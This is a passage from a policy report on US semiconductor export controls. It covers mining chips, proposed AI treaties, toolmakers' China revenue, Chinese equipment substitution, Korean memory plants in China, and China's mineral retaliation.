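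An import ban would be worse for American miners. Miners in Kazakhstan or Russia would keep buying the latest Chinese machines, and American miners' share of bitcoin mining would shrink unless Block and other non-Chinese suppliers could fill the gap. American miners who already own Chinese machines would also have to worry about spare parts.

The risk to the grid is a better argument for an import ban than for a foundry control. At 15 to 20 watts per TH/s, a fleet the size of Bitdeer's would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. If someone switched off that much demand on one grid at once, the operators would have seconds to respond. But stopping Bitmain from getting new chips would not affect the machines already plugged in. Inspecting firmware, or requiring miners to keep their machines off the open internet, would address the danger more directly and cost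 much less.

The evidence available by early December 2026 reasonably supports checking who is behind an order for mining chips, but only weakly supports restricting the chips themselves. BIS restricts them anyway for Chinese designers, as a side effect of a rule about AI. It could narrow that effect by granting licenses for chips that have no multiply-accumulate circuits.

#### Proposals to control chips other than AI chips

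Some proposed international agreements on AI would go further than current US rules. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight. Three include export controls on AI chips, and two of those also cover chipmaking equipment. Only the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues also includes export controls on non-AI chips. Under that treaty, the United States and China would lead a halt to the most advanced AI.

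The reason for such a control would be that ordinary processors and gaming cards can do some AI work, and developers may learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and general processors from their analysis and say that others still need to study whether these chips could be used to break an agreement. Mining chips cannot multiply, so the reasoning does not apply to them.

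Inspectors would still have to confirm that wafers labelled as mining chips really contain them, because six of the eight proposals involve tracking chip production. Mining sites would also complicate the search for hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, and that cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. A large mine also uses a great deal of power and cooling, so a government could hide AI chips in one. Inspectors might therefore have to visit mines, even though mining chips themselves are harmless.

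## Effects on toolmakers, Chinese suppliers and materials

Toolmakers warned from the start that export controls would cost them sales and create Chinese competitors. Since 2022 their sales in China have surged and then fallen relative to their sales elsewhere, while Chinese toolmakers have more than doubled their share of the home market. Beijing has also restricted exports of minerals that Western industry needs. Some of this would have happened without the controls, because China was already subsidising its chip industry and chipmakers buy tools in cycles.

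### Toolmakers' sales in China

The table shows how much of each company's revenue came from China. Applied Materials' financial year ends in October, and those of Lam Research and KLA end in June.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Latest figure for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASML | 29% | 36% | 33% | 19% (January to September) |
| Applied Materials | 27% | 37% | 30% | 25% (August to October) |
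| Lam Research | 26% | 42% | 34% | 35% (July to September) |
| KLA | 27% | 43% | 33% | Mid-20s expected over time |

Tokyo Electron followed a similar path. China accounted for about 44 percent of its sales in the year to March 2024 and about half in spring 2024. The share fell to 34.1 percent in the year to March 2026, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026).

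Published figures for a company's sales to China can differ because some count only machines and others include servicing. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) puts China's share of ASML's total revenue at 36 percent for 2024, while the Hindustan Times puts its share of equipment sales at 40 percent, up from about 15 percent in 2022. The totals also include sales to foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's.

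#### What drove the surge and the fall

The share of a company's sales that comes from China can rise because sales there grow or because sales elsewhere fall. KLA's *Segment Reporting and Geographic Information* and Applied Materials' *Industry Segment Operations* provide the figures needed to separate the two effects. The third column below shows how much the share would have changed if sales in China had stayed at the previous year's level, and the last column shows the rest of the change.

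| Company and period | Change in China's share | From sales outside China | From sales in China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KLA, 2023 to 2024 | +15.5 points | +6.5 | +9.0 |
| Applied Materials, 2023 to 2024 | +9.9 points | +2.5 | +7.4 |
| KLA, 2024 to 2025 | −9.5 points | −8.7 | −0.8 |
| Applied Materials, 2024 to 2025 | −7.2 points | −3.5 | −3.7 |

Most of the surge came from increased Chinese buying, though weak demand elsewhere exaggerated it, especially at KLA. In 2025, by contrast, KLA's Chinese revenue slipped only from $4.20 billion to $4.04 billion, and China's share of its revenue fell mainly because customers in Taiwan and Korea were spending heavily on AI chips and memory.

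The controls caused part of the surge, since Chinese factories stocked up before each deadline. ASML also had a backlog of orders from 2021 and 2022, and when other customers postponed deliveries in 2023, it shipped machines that Chinese factories had ordered earlier. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* (2026) also credits Made in China 2025, the industrial plan that Beijing adopted in 2015. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how much each cause contributed. Stockpiling probably explains the timing of the surge better than its size, because a factory that buys a machine early for fear of a ban would often have bought it later anyway.

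In 2026 the American companies' Chinese sales were still large in dollars. Reuters' *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand* (2026) reports that Applied's sales in China rose about 35 percent in a year, to $2.64 billion a quarter, even as China's share of its revenue fell from 29 to 25 percent. China accounted for 35 percent of Lam's record quarterly revenue of $8.22 billion (Lam Research, 2026), or about $2.9 billion. That share was up from 26 percent a quarter earlier, but Asianet Newsable's *LRCX Stock Tumbles Overnight Despite Record Profits* (2026) reports that Lam expects it to fall substantially again in December as domestic Chinese customers buy less.

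ASML's forecasts imply that its Chinese revenue will fall in absolute terms as well as in share, from about €10.8 billion in 2025 to roughly €9 billion in 2026. TrendForce reports that ASML expected about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, and the company's latest forecast for total sales is €44 to €45 billion. KLA's Chinese revenue fell by about a third between the September 2025 and March 2026 quarters, according to OpenCapital's *China — Revenue*, and Henry Fund (2026) reports that management expects a Chinese share in the mid-20s percent. These forecasts may be too low, since ASML has underestimated its Chinese share before. In July 2025 it predicted around 25 percent for the year, and the result was 33 percent.

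#### Sales the controls blocked

The companies' own estimates are a more direct measure of lost business. Lam said in October 2022 that the new US rules would cost it $2.0 to $2.5 billion in 2023. In October 2025 Applied estimated that the Affiliates Rule would cut its revenue by about $600 million in the next financial year, although the government suspended the rule weeks later. These estimates do not subtract gains from other orders. Lam's total sales in China still rose by more than a third between its 2023 and 2024 financial years, because orders from factories for older chips more than replaced those it had to refuse.

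The Applied Materials penalty suggests how much one customer can matter to a toolmaker. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that Applied moved the assembly and testing of some tools to South Korea to avoid losing business after a customer was added to the Entity List. Its compliance staff wrongly concluded that this made the tools foreign. The $252 million penalty was twice the value of the transactions, so the sales were worth about $126 million.

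### Studies of market value and research

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines American companies whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. Around the announcement, the suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 percent more than the wider market's movement would predict, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in all. The suppliers later had less bank lending, lower profits and fewer employees. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under any control, and the study found no sign that they replaced those customers with others in the United States or friendly countries.

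Comparing share prices over a few days is a good way to separate the effect of an announcement from that of the AI boom or a general slump. But it measures what investors expected, and they were often too pessimistic about toolmakers, whose sales to China reached record levels after the 2022 rules. The sample also covers suppliers in many industries, so the $130 billion is not an estimate of what the tool controls cost Applied, Lam and KLA.

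If lower sales reduced research, they would affect security as well as profits, because the controls depend on Western tools staying ahead. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group forecast that a complete ban on selling chips to China would cause American chip companies to lose 37 percent of their revenue and 18 percentage points of world market share, and then to cut research deeply. A later CSIS study of 30 semiconductor firms found that the controls had not harmed innovation. The two findings are compatible because the government never imposed a complete ban.

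The toolmakers' accounts are closer to the CSIS finding. Applied Materials reports that its research spending rose from $3.10 billion in 2023 to $3.57 billion in 2025. It grew by 10 percent in 2025, while Chinese revenue fell by 16 percent. KLA's research spending across its three segments dipped by less than 1 percent in 2024, when its Chinese revenue peaked, and rose by 6 percent in 2025. So research budgets do not seem to follow Chinese sales closely. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* reports research spending of €4.7 billion, or about 14 percent of sales.

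None of this shows what the companies would have spent on research without controls. Sales to China were high for most of the period, and AI demand then sustained sales, so toolmakers have not yet had to plan research budgets while sales were weak both in China and elsewhere. A study of these years could easily miss a harm that appears only in the next slump.

#### What a wider ban would cost now

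The MATCH Act would put more of the toolmakers' sales at risk. IO+ estimates that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in Chinese sales, far more than the $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue that people usually cite. The $9 billion figure is close to ASML's total expected sales in China in 2026, so it assumes that ASML would lose almost the entire market.

ASML could probably resell many of the machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) describes customers who want to place orders for 2030 and demand that exceeds ASML's planned output for 2027 and 2028. But those customers mostly want equipment for advanced chips, and a factory that needs an EUV machine will not take an older DUV model instead. Servicing is harder to redirect, because the work exists only where the machines are. Tokyo Electron could also lose servicing work.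 Its parts, maintenance and modification business brought in ¥626 billion worldwide in the year to March 2026.

### Chinese toolmakers

Chinese suppliers' share of China's market for chipmaking tools rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate Bernstein gave the Hindustan Times. Foreign companies lost share, but the market grew from $29.6 billion in 2021 to $49.6 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Even if Chinese suppliers had already held a quarter of the market in 2024, foreign companies would have sold about $37 billion of tools in China, more than the whole market in 2021.

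The Chinese government funds chip factories and toolmakers through its national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, which raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government also required companies seeking approval to build or expand a factory to show that at least half of their new equipment would be Chinese. Beijing had not published the rule, and officials made exceptions where no suitable Chinese tool existed, which may be why Chinese toolmakers' market share is still much closer to a quarter than a half.

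Chinese companies' progress varies by type of tool, and they are strongest in cleaning and in the less demanding kinds of etching and deposition. Naura and AMEC, the best-known Chinese makers of etching tools, already sell to the country's largest factories. TrendForce notes that after delivery, a domestic tool must still pass tests of reliability and yield in mass production.

#### DUV and EUV machines

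Lithography is Chinese toolmakers' weakest area. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing a DUV immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. The machine was designed for 28 nm chips, though multiple patterning could allow it to make more advanced ones. Chinese companies planned to build about five immersion machines in 2026, while ASML sold 45 in the third quarter alone. Most of that gap is due to the difficulty of making machines that run reliably all day with the overlay accuracy that multiple patterning needs.

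Reuters reported in December 2025 that China also had a prototype EUV machine. A team including former ASML engineers had finished it early that year in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, with Huawei coordinating companies and institutes across the country. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. One obstacle was the optics, which ASML buys from Zeiss.

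ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, was calm about Chinese competition in October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) quotes him as saying that people had been discussing a Chinese rival for 25 years. He conceded that losing access to ASML's tools would give China much more motivation, but thought it still had a very long way to go. Fouquet has a reason to reassure shareholders, but ASML also has a reason to exaggerate the Chinese threat when it lobbies against new controls, as its finance chief did that month.

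#### Did the controls speed up substitution?

China's effort to develop its own chipmaking equipment began before the controls, and the government would be subsidising toolmakers today even without them. A national research programme on chipmaking equipment started in 2008 and included work on EUV. The Big Fund dates from 2014 and Made in China 2025 from 2015, both before the US action against Fujian Jinhua in 2018.

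Chinese suppliers' gains sped up after 2021. They gained at most 10 percentage points between 2014 and 2021, or about 1.4 points a year, and then at least 15 points in five years, or 3 points a year.

| | Share of the Chinese tool market in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| If the pace of 2014 to 2021 had continued | 17% at most |
| Bernstein's estimate | More than 25% |

The difference is at least 8 percentage points, worth about $4 billion a year in a $50 billion market. That isn't all due to the controls. New industries often grow slowly at first and then quickly, and the money invested after 2014 would have taken years to produce good tools even without the controls. After 2021, China also built many factories for older chips, where domestic tools are easiest to use.

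Still, the controls made chipmakers more willing to try Chinese tools. They used to have every reason to choose a proven American machine over an untested Chinese one. After October 2022, they had to consider that the American supplier might withdraw its engineers or stop sending parts, as had already happened at Jinhua. Testing Chinese tools helped them prepare for that. It also gave the toolmakers demanding customers willing to help them fix their mistakes, which subsidies alone could not do. The controls therefore probably account for a substantial part of the 8 points.

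Lithography, however, faces the oldest and strictest ban but shows the least substitution, which suggests that controls are not the main cause. Chinese companies have advanced fastest where the technology is easiest to copy, even though foreign toolmakers could often still sell comparable equipment for older factories. US rules also hinder substitution by restricting parts for Chinese toolmakers, many of which BIS added to the Entity List in December 2024. Controls seem to have made China more eager to replace every kind of foreign tool, but its progress on each has depended on how hard the tool is to make.

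### Samsung and SK Hynix in China

Two of the largest foreign chipmakers in China, Samsung and SK Hynix, are Korean. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory at a plant in Dalian that it bought from Intel. By most estimates, the Xi'an plant makes more than a third of Samsung's flash memory, and the Wuxi plant makes a similar share of SK Hynix's DRAM. These plants can exceed the thresholds in the 2022 rule, so nearly everything they buy from American suppliers could need a licence.

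BIS first exempted them for a year. In October 2023 it made them "validated end users", which let them receive approved American goods indefinitely without individual licences. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the status, calling it a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage because no American-owned chip factory in China had the same privilege. Three facilities in China lost the status at the end of 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier.

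BIS expected the change to produce about 1,000 more licence applications a year, twenty times as many as it had expected from the tool entry added in 2022. It said it would let the companies keep their factories running but not expand them or upgrade their technology. In late December 2025 Reuters reported that the US government had given Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences to bring in tools during 2026. The licences spare them from applying for each shipment, but they need new approval for 2027.

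The cause is easy to identify here because only American rules changed. The effect so far is mostly uncertainty. A flash memory factory must keep adding layers to its chips to compete, and a company will hesitate to spend billions on one if its permission to maintain the equipment lasts a year. If the plants gradually become outdated, some of their business may go to new factories in Korea and some to YMTC and CXMT, the Chinese memory makers that the controls were meant to hold back. American toolmakers would also lose sales, because the Korean-owned plants are among their steadier customers in China.

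### Gallium, germanium, antimony and rare earths

China controls a large part of the supply of several minerals and has used this control to respond to American and allied restrictions. It produces about 98 percent of the world's raw gallium and more than half of its germanium. Gallium is used in radio and power chips, and germanium is used in fibre-optic cables and infrared lenses. The other minerals include antimony, which is used in flame retardants and ammunition, and rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets, including those that position the wafer in a lithography machine.

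| Chinese measure | What came just before | Status after the 2025 truce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licences for gallium and germanium, announced 3 July 2023 | Dutch rule on DUV machines, 30 June | In force |
| Licences for antimony, from 15 September 2024 | No single event | In force |
| Ban on exporting all three to the United States, 3 December 2024 | US tool and HBM rules, 2 December | Suspended, originally until 27 November 2026 |
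| Licences for seven rare earths, 4 April 2025 | New US tariffs, 2 April | In force |
| Wider rare earth controls, 9 October 2025 | Affiliates Rule, 29 September | Suspended, originally until 10 November 2026 |

China's ban of December 2024 was almost certainly retaliation, as it came a day after new US rules, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes it as an apparent response to them. But the rare earth licences of April 2025, which did the most damage to Western industry that spring, were a response to tariffs. Carmakers ran short of magnets, and Ford stopped a plant in Chicago for a week. China had already held back rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, so it would probably have developed this means of retaliation without any controls on chips, though the controls gave it more occasions to use it.

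China's October 2025 rules borrowed from American methods. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Beijing would have reviewed exports case by case if they were for making chips at 14 nm and below or the tools to produce them. The rules could have applied to ASML and TSMC, much as the foreign direct product rule does. The threat of these rules also led Washington to suspend the Affiliates Rule.

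China's suspensions are temporary and expire on different dates. The two-month extension of the truce prolonged the American suspension to 10 January 2027, and if the truce then failed, either side could bring back its restrictions without writing new ones. China suspended its mineral ban but kept the licence requirement and the prohibition on sales to the American military. Chinese officials can therefore still slow individual shipments, and they learn from licence applications who uses the metals and for what.

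The direct economic cost to the US of losing Chinese gallium and germanium would be modest. In 2024 the US Geological Survey modelled which American industries would run short if China stopped exporting both metals, and estimated that US output would fall by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. Price changes can be much larger. The price of antimony roughly tripled during 2024, rising both before and after the ban, and American buyers began importing unusually large quantities through Thailand and Mexico. Minerals, like chips, can reach a banned buyer through a third country. A long embargo would also encourage mines and refineries elsewhere, so China risks driving buyers to other suppliers.

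IO+ reports that people expect Beijing to further limit raw material exports to both Europe and the United States if the MATCH Act passes. A rare earth shortage would be the more serious threat, because it would stop production in many industries at once and new refineries take years to build.

### Older logic and memory chips

A dispute over the Dutch company Nexperia has already shown how quickly the supply of simple chips can fail. Nexperia makes cheap transistors, diodes and basic logic chips for cars, and sends about 70 percent of them to China for packaging. Its owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. On 30 September 2025, a day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese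 plant, and Honda had to stop or cut production at North American factories.

The Affiliates Rule was not the only cause. The Dutch government said it acted because Nexperia's chief executive was moving technology and money out of Europe, and it had worried about the company before. But Dutch court documents showed that American officials had said months earlier that Nexperia would probably have to remove him to get an exemption from the rule. China began allowing exports again after the truce of 30 October, and the Dutch suspended their order in November.

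Any shortage of 28 nm chips would develop more slowly. If the MATCH Act stopped Chinese expansion, factories elsewhere would have to add the missing capacity. Lam's finance chief, Doug Bettinger, expected spending on factories for older chips outside China to grow little in 2026 and to strengthen in 2027. A new factory takes a couple of years to reach full production, so a shortage that began in 2027 could last until about the end of the decade.

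ASML expects its equipment sales to memory makers worldwide, including those in China, to rise by about 75 percent in 2026. Much of that spending is on HBM and the newest DRAM for AI servers, while the large suppliers are phasing out older types such as DDR4. Chinese companies are among the few still adding capacity for these older types, so buyers of televisions, routers and cheap computers have more to lose from a ban on older machines than AI companies.
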